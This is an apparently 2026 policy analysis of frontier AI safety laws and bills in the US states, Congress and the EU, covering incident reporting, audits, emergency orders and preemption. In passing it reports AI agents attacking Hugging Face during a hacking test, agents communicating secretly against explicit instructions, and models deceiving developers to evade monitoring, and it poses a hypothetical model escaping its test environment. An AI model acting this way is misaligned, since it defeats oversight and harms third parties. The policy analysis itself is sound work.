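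The main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so smaller ones are exempt from most of these fines. A company that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither statute provides for officials to refuse a filing because a model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

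The state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot see them. An earlier draft of the law would have made developers publish the assessments, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood that July.

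California and Illinois protect employees who tell officials about a catastrophic danger or a violation. These protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff must rely on general whistleblower law. If a covered employee in California shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's rewritten act contains no such protection.

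In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to recognise private bodies that assess AI safety, and AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors and keep them independent of their clients. Both could make existing duties easier to enforce, but as originally proposed, neither limited how dangerous a model could be.

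South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China's binding rules for generative AI mainly concern content, not catastrophic risk.

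### Two stricter rules that failed

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

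Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and tests it on a network with a known security hole. If the developer's own safety framework does not forbid this, the developer has probably not violated SB 53, however careless the test was. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that running the test was a failure of reasonable care. This is the main difference between a disclosure duty and a substantive duty in American AI law.

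Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models above a computing threshold, and reserves most duties for large companies. SB 53's lighter duties therefore probably mattered more to him than which models it covered.

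New York came closer to imposing a substantive duty. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. S. 8828 then repealed the original article, including the ban, and replaced it with text similar to California's law. Some summaries, such as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, still describe the ban as part of the law.

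### Why the disclosure duties survived

CSIS compared the state bills and found that the strictest ones failed, while those resembling what companies already did became law. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Requiring these frameworks therefore changed little for those companies and mainly affected developers that had published less.

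By requiring disclosure, legislators also avoided the hardest decision, how much risk to accept. To enforce New York's original ban, a court would have had to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable, even though experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A court can much more easily decide whether a company published a document. Disclosure can also produce some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing, so it is a reasonable first step even for someone who wants stricter rules later.

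The history of compulsory audits suggests that what legislators will accept can change. According to CSIS, New York removed an audit duty from its bill before enacting it, and California added one in July 2025 and later dropped it. California's audits would have started in 2030, to give auditors time to prepare. Illinois then enacted a similar duty in 2026, starting in 2028. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, so the audit duty does not set a limit on risk.

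CSIS calls the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and notes that none of the newer state bills it compared includes such a requirement. In 2026, however, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

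### How far the European duty goes

Article 55 requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from its models. This duty is substantive, so a developer that follows a weak plan can still break the law. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can demand better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. No American state has comparable power under its frontier AI law.

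The AI Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce risk. Under the safety chapter of the code of practice, each developer defines the level of risk it will accept and agrees not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Developers therefore set much of their own standard, as they do in the United States, though the Commission can challenge a standard it considers too weak.

The code also requires developers who sign it to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. This resembles a safety case for an oil platform, except that the developer does not have to wait for approval. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but it is still bound by Article 55 and must show in some other way that it complies.

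### How a published promise becomes enforceable

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to write, implement and publish a safety plan. In the final version, the California Legislature also required them to "comply with" the plan and made violating it punishable. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

A vague promise in a developer's framework is legally safer for the company than a precise one, even though the precise one would do more for the public. Suppose a framework promises that two employees will approve every copy of a model's weights, and one employee makes a copy alone. The Attorney General has to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it. If the framework instead promises only "appropriate controls" on copying, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that letting one person approve a copy was inappropriate.

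SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased model weights and manages internal use. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. However, it sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be.

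A developer can also weaken its framework later without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a commitment could therefore amend the framework first.

Developers can keep their more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the pledge to pause, would remain a separate voluntary policy. If the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would not have violated the duty to follow the compliance framework, though a misleading statement about it could still have been illegal. Anthropic may have kept the documents separate simply for convenience.

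A $1 million fine is unlikely to make a large developer rewrite its safety framework. The developer may worry more about lawsuits, because a victim could cite a broken promise in the framework as evidence of negligence. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations of their frontier AI laws, while California does not. All three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so victims could still sue for negligence.

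Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 has led developers to promise less. Comparing their frameworks from before and after January 2026 would provide some evidence, although companies also revise them for other reasons, such as competition.

### Incidents that may not have to be reported

The California Legislature narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident considerably between July 2025 and the final text that September. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition.

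| Event | Draft of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable, except in a test designed to provoke this | Same exception, and reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
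| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

Under the enacted definition, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

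The definition also helps explain why the Institute for Law & AI thought the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 probably did not have to be reported. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and no known damage near $1 billion. The rule on deception is the most likely to apply. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and was not designed to make agents deceive the company, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But getting around a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive, and it is debatable whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

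Other behaviour looks more like deception. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that agents being tested used defunct websites to communicate secretly, despite explicit instructions not to. A developer would have to report even this only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

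If the Hugging Face attack did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it identified its own agents as the attackers. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 23 July. In California the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company may get more time if it monitors its agents poorly. A report would also have been confidential, so the public would not necessarily have learned anything sooner.

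New York's original bill would have covered more of these events. It included cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request or a developer's controls failed critically, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require actual harm, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a federal discussion draft doesn't either. New York's new office may be able to restore some of the original bill's coverage, because S. 8828 lets it adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

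The EU's code is also broader. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, even if no one is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify under that rule, at least if the AI Act covers the model involved.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 or Article 55. This is weak evidence that developers have complied, because California's law had been in force for less than a year and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their laws.

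California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has used older powers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September and, at the end of the month, subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the attack and other cybersecurity incidents. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

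On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in law is a danger or disturbance affecting a whole community (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

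These claims come from general law, so Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI broke its framework or failed to report a critical safety incident. If he wins, developers could face something close to the duty of reasonable care in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, but a court would decide after an incident what they should have done. A loss or a settlement without a ruling on the law would leave open whether developers have such a duty.

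According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepts third-party oversight, among other conditions. Such an order would restrict OpenAI much more than a $1 million fine, but the court might not grant it.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. If the first report contains no incidents, outsiders will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, developers failed to report a serious incident, or the law's definition of a critical safety incident excluded what happened.

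## What duties are before the US Congress?

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, but by September 2026 its members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The requirements in bills aimed at catastrophic risk range from disclosure duties much like California's to a licence and limits on how fast models may improve.

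The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the most detailed picture of how a federal duty could work. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it on 23 July. Trahan has since announced a revision, but the original text is still useful because its details are public.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of any lower tiers. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

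| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; send the government summaries of the risks from internal use; register |
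| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test would bring many well-funded laboratories into the second tier even if their revenue is below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

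The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. An incident report that arrives 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

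- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under the single-incident rule, a model that emptied a million bank accounts in unrelated thefts might not meet the definition, regardless of the total loss.

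### Benefits against risks

An IVO would judge a very large developer's safety measures against a standard the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The measures meet this standard if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large both are.

This test is more lenient than it may sound. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe (all figures invented). The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the chance of the catastrophe, reducing the expected harm by $5 billion. Learned Hand's formula and the British test of reasonable practicability would both require the precaution. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not, at least if read literally, because the benefits already exceed the risk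 without the precaution.

The test also permits more danger from a more useful model, even if the benefits go to its customers and the danger falls on everyone else. It depends on two very uncertain estimates, and a developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could justify almost any risk.

A developer that failed the test would not necessarily have to do anything about it. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of that response. The bill sets fines for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer it, but none specifically for leaving the risk too high. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies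 close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers training and internal use as well as release. It would work in stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
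2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. A final order can follow, lasting 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If a developer requests a hearing on the last possible day, the Secretary could have only five days between the decision and the end of the provisional order. Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds, but they could overturn an arbitrary final order. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could be punished by up to ten years in prison.

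The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear how close the catastrophe would have to be. A Secretary could read the definition broadly, because a model can present a risk today of a disaster that is years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have asked a court to block the export controls that took its newest models offline, provided imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for them. Officials might have avoided such a challenge by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals.

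### A break-in during a test

Suppose a developer has had $2 billion in revenue and spent $3 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. During an internal test of its hacking ability, the model leaves the test environment and enters another company's network.

The developer counts as a large frontier developer because its model is above the computing threshold and the developer itself is above both thresholds for the second tier but below both for the third. If the bill were fully in force, the developer would already have had to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The framework would have to explain how the developer handles incidents and decides whether to use a model internally. But the developer would not need an IVO, so nobody would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. It also would not yet need to publish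 a report on the model, because it has not released the model.

Whether it must report the break-in depends on the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them | No, unless the model also copied its own weights out or reached another developer's |
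| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Only if the harm is enormous |
| The developer loses control of the model | Probably |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only if it used deception, the test was not designed to provoke this, and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Loss of control is the most likely to apply. Unlike California's law, the bill does not require anyone to be hurt, and it makes no exception for tests. But it does not define loss of control. If the developer told the model to attack a practice network and entered the wrong address, the developer could argue that the model did as instructed and that staff could have stopped it at any time. The argument would be much weaker if the model had gotten onto the internet on its own.

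If the break-in qualifies, the developer must report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If the network belongs to a hospital and patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill does not require the developer to tell the hospital, though other laws might.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, excludes structured testing, so it might not cover the same break-in. The developer could argue that the whole break-in was part of a structured test. A regulator could reply that the test ended when the model left its test environment, because the company it broke into never agreed to take part. The exclusion makes sense for what happens inside a test, since developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour safely to study it. But several of the worst incidents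 of 2026 began as tests, including the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays within the test environment.

A shutdown requirement has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

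### The November revision and its rivals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill would let stronger state laws stand and would add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Under the July text, self-improvement counts only if it creates a risk of one of the listed kinds of incident. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both changes.

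Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of the revised bill was still unreleased on 29 November, so it is unclear what developers would have to do about the new category. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

Two stronger proposals appeared at about the same time. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The first row of the table comes from the July bill, and the rest follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

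| Proposal | Main duty | Who assesses safety | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | IVOs, for the largest developers | Barred in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing a model | IVOs | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside the companies | Survive |

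All four would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act's licence alone would not have prevented the break-in in the example, which happened before release.

The SAFE AI Act covers internal use more directly, because government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The company whose network the model entered could therefore sue and, depending on the final wording, might not have to prove that the developer was careless.

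The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models improve or how many resources go into building them, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources would probably be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because computing power is easier to measure. But a developer that found a more efficient training method could make a much more dangerous model without exceeding its computing limit.

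Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its duties would start only after 18 months. The original FRONTIER Act might not require developers to hire IVOs much sooner. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year after the first suitable one was licensed.

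Developers have also drafted bills. In October Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim openly favours tougher regulation, but a bill could make such a release harder to prevent if it gave officials a narrow new power and took away broader ones. The July FRONTIER Act carries some of this risk, because its emergency procedure would replace other federal powers over imminent catastrophic risks.

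### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026 senators were discussing a federal duty of care for frontier developers, combined with a power to block unsafe models. The reported bill came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, it could cover careless behaviour that a developer's own framework does not forbid.

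The senators had not settled what "reasonable" care would mean. Suppose the developer in the example could have prevented the break-in by cutting its test computers off from the internet, which would have delayed the test by two weeks. If reasonable care means doing what other developers do, whether the developer was careful depends on whether the others also test with a connection. If it means taking every precaution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, a court has to estimate how likely the break-in was. Congress could also let a regulator publish standards and treat any developer that follows them as careful. That would be more predictable, but developers would have less reason to guard against dangers the standards missed.

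The talks did not produce a bill that autumn. On 9 October, Hashim and Irwin described the Thune-Klobuchar proposal as a long way from a deal. In December, their newsletter, Transformer, counted three serious frontier AI bills, and the proposal was not among them.

A separate proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would give developers a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to "users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. On that wording, the duty would protect someone a chatbot harms, but perhaps not the company whose network the model entered, because that company may never have used the model.

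### Should federal law be a ceiling or a floor?

When Congress displaces state law, it can set a ceiling, which bars states from adding stricter duties on the same subject, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less.

A federal rule requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours would displace a state's 24-hour rule if it were a ceiling, but not if it were a floor. Either would displace a 15-day state deadline like California's. Some state laws are harder to classify. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only if someone has been hurt. That deadline is stricter than the federal one, but the law covers fewer incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective".

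The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could cause disputes over whether the bill covers existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws", which could suggest that older ones would survive.

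The bill's preemption of state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports may not cover a state ban on unreasonably dangerous models. The bill might therefore displace the mild laws that states have passed but allow the stricter kind that California and New York rejected. A court could still find that a particular ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

The bill would leave general laws in place, so it would probably not stop lawsuits like California's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI.

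The FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state laws already covered fewer subjects than the one in the draft it came from, but it had no expiry date. Obernolte and Trahan published that 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. For three years, it would have displaced state laws on how companies build AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

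A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft, writing that technology companies would use its preemption provision to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought that its preemption made it harmful overall.

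Supporters of a single national rulebook argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow and slow the adoption of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 were enacted in 2025, so it provides little evidence about a handful of frontier safety laws that share most of their wording.

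A better argument for a ceiling is that states may impose contradictory duties, which a company releasing one model nationwide could not satisfy. That hasn't happened so far with the frontier laws. But if the federal law turned out to be weak, a ceiling would prevent states from correcting for it while Congress decided whether to act again.

### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Data centers affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods, so the poll does not show how many people voted because of concern about catastrophic risk.

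The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will expire. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A vote this month looks unlikely because the bill is being rewritten and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. Some Democrats had feared that Republicans would use these last weeks to push through their own bill.

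The new Democratic majority can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. With everyone voting, that is 31 more votes than the Democrats' confirmed seats in the House and 11 more in the Senate. In February the White House helped defeat a frontier AI bill in Utah, calling it "unfixable", and in March it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would probably resist a licence or a floor, though it has restricted individual models itself.

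The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

The duties most like existing state law may be the easiest to pass. At the conference that Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing. But developers may support such a law mainly to be free of state rules, and a federal minimum would still let states set stricter ones. States may also act if Congress does not. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has said that he will work with the legislature from January on a report that recommends emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

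## Who should check that a duty is met?

For now, developers do most of the checking themselves, as they do under California's law. The FRONTIER Act would have private organizations check the largest developers, while the SAFE AI Act draft would send government evaluators into the companies.

| | The developer's own staff | A private auditor or IVO | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything, at any time | What the contract or the law gives them | What the developer agrees to, unless a law requires more |
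| Skill | They know their own models best | High at a few small organizations, unproven elsewhere | Strong on classified subjects such as weapons, short of AI specialists |
| Independence | Their employer profits from a good result | Weak if the client chooses and pays them | No client to please, but open to political pressure and the hope of a job at a developer |
| Power to act | Can stop a model at once if managers agree | Can report a problem or refuse to certify | Can stop a model only if a law allows it |

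### The Boeing 737 MAX

A government with full legal power over a product can still have to rely on the maker's word. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic for a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block a model that fails. The FAA must approve every new type of airliner, but it has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them.

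Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had raised safety concerns inside the company without passing them on to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

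An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had left Boeing to do much of the work that would have given the FAA a reason to refuse.

Flying grew safer for decades while the FAA delegated some safety checks to manufacturers, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system in 2020 but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

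An AI regulator would probably face even more pressure to delegate, because a developer's staff may be the only people who know a new model well. A law could reserve a few questions for officials, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen, and let the developer answer the rest.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

A private auditor is more independent than an employee, but it usually wants the client to hire it again. The best experiment on how much this matters took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that might pollute heavily must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 plants over two years. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly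 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers picked about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
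- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers had engineers recheck a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it.

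The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest auditors.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The difference drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers limit the influence of the highest 1% of readings.

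Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues plausibly suggest that truthful audits gave milder offenders little reason to clean up, because the regulator rarely punished them severely. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

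The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
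| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No agency |
| FRONTIER Act, auditors | The developer | The developer | No routine recheck |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The Commerce Department oversees IVOs and can revoke their licences |

Illinois also leaves the developer to arrange its own yearly audit, so the developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor. All these American arrangements resemble Gujarat's usual system more than they resemble the experiment.

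The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. But a developer that dislikes an audit could still hire a different auditor the following year.

Congress could also copy the experiment's practice of paying auditors from a central pool, funded by a fee like the one the bill already charges large developers to cover registration. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organizations can competently examine a frontier model.

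Whether a second audit can show that the first was lenient depends on what the auditor measures. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar emissions readings from the same chimney, and a second team could repeat a jailbreak test on an identical copy of a model. But two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, so a different answer would not show that the first auditor had been lenient.

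Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, replied that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure.

### Private regulators that compete

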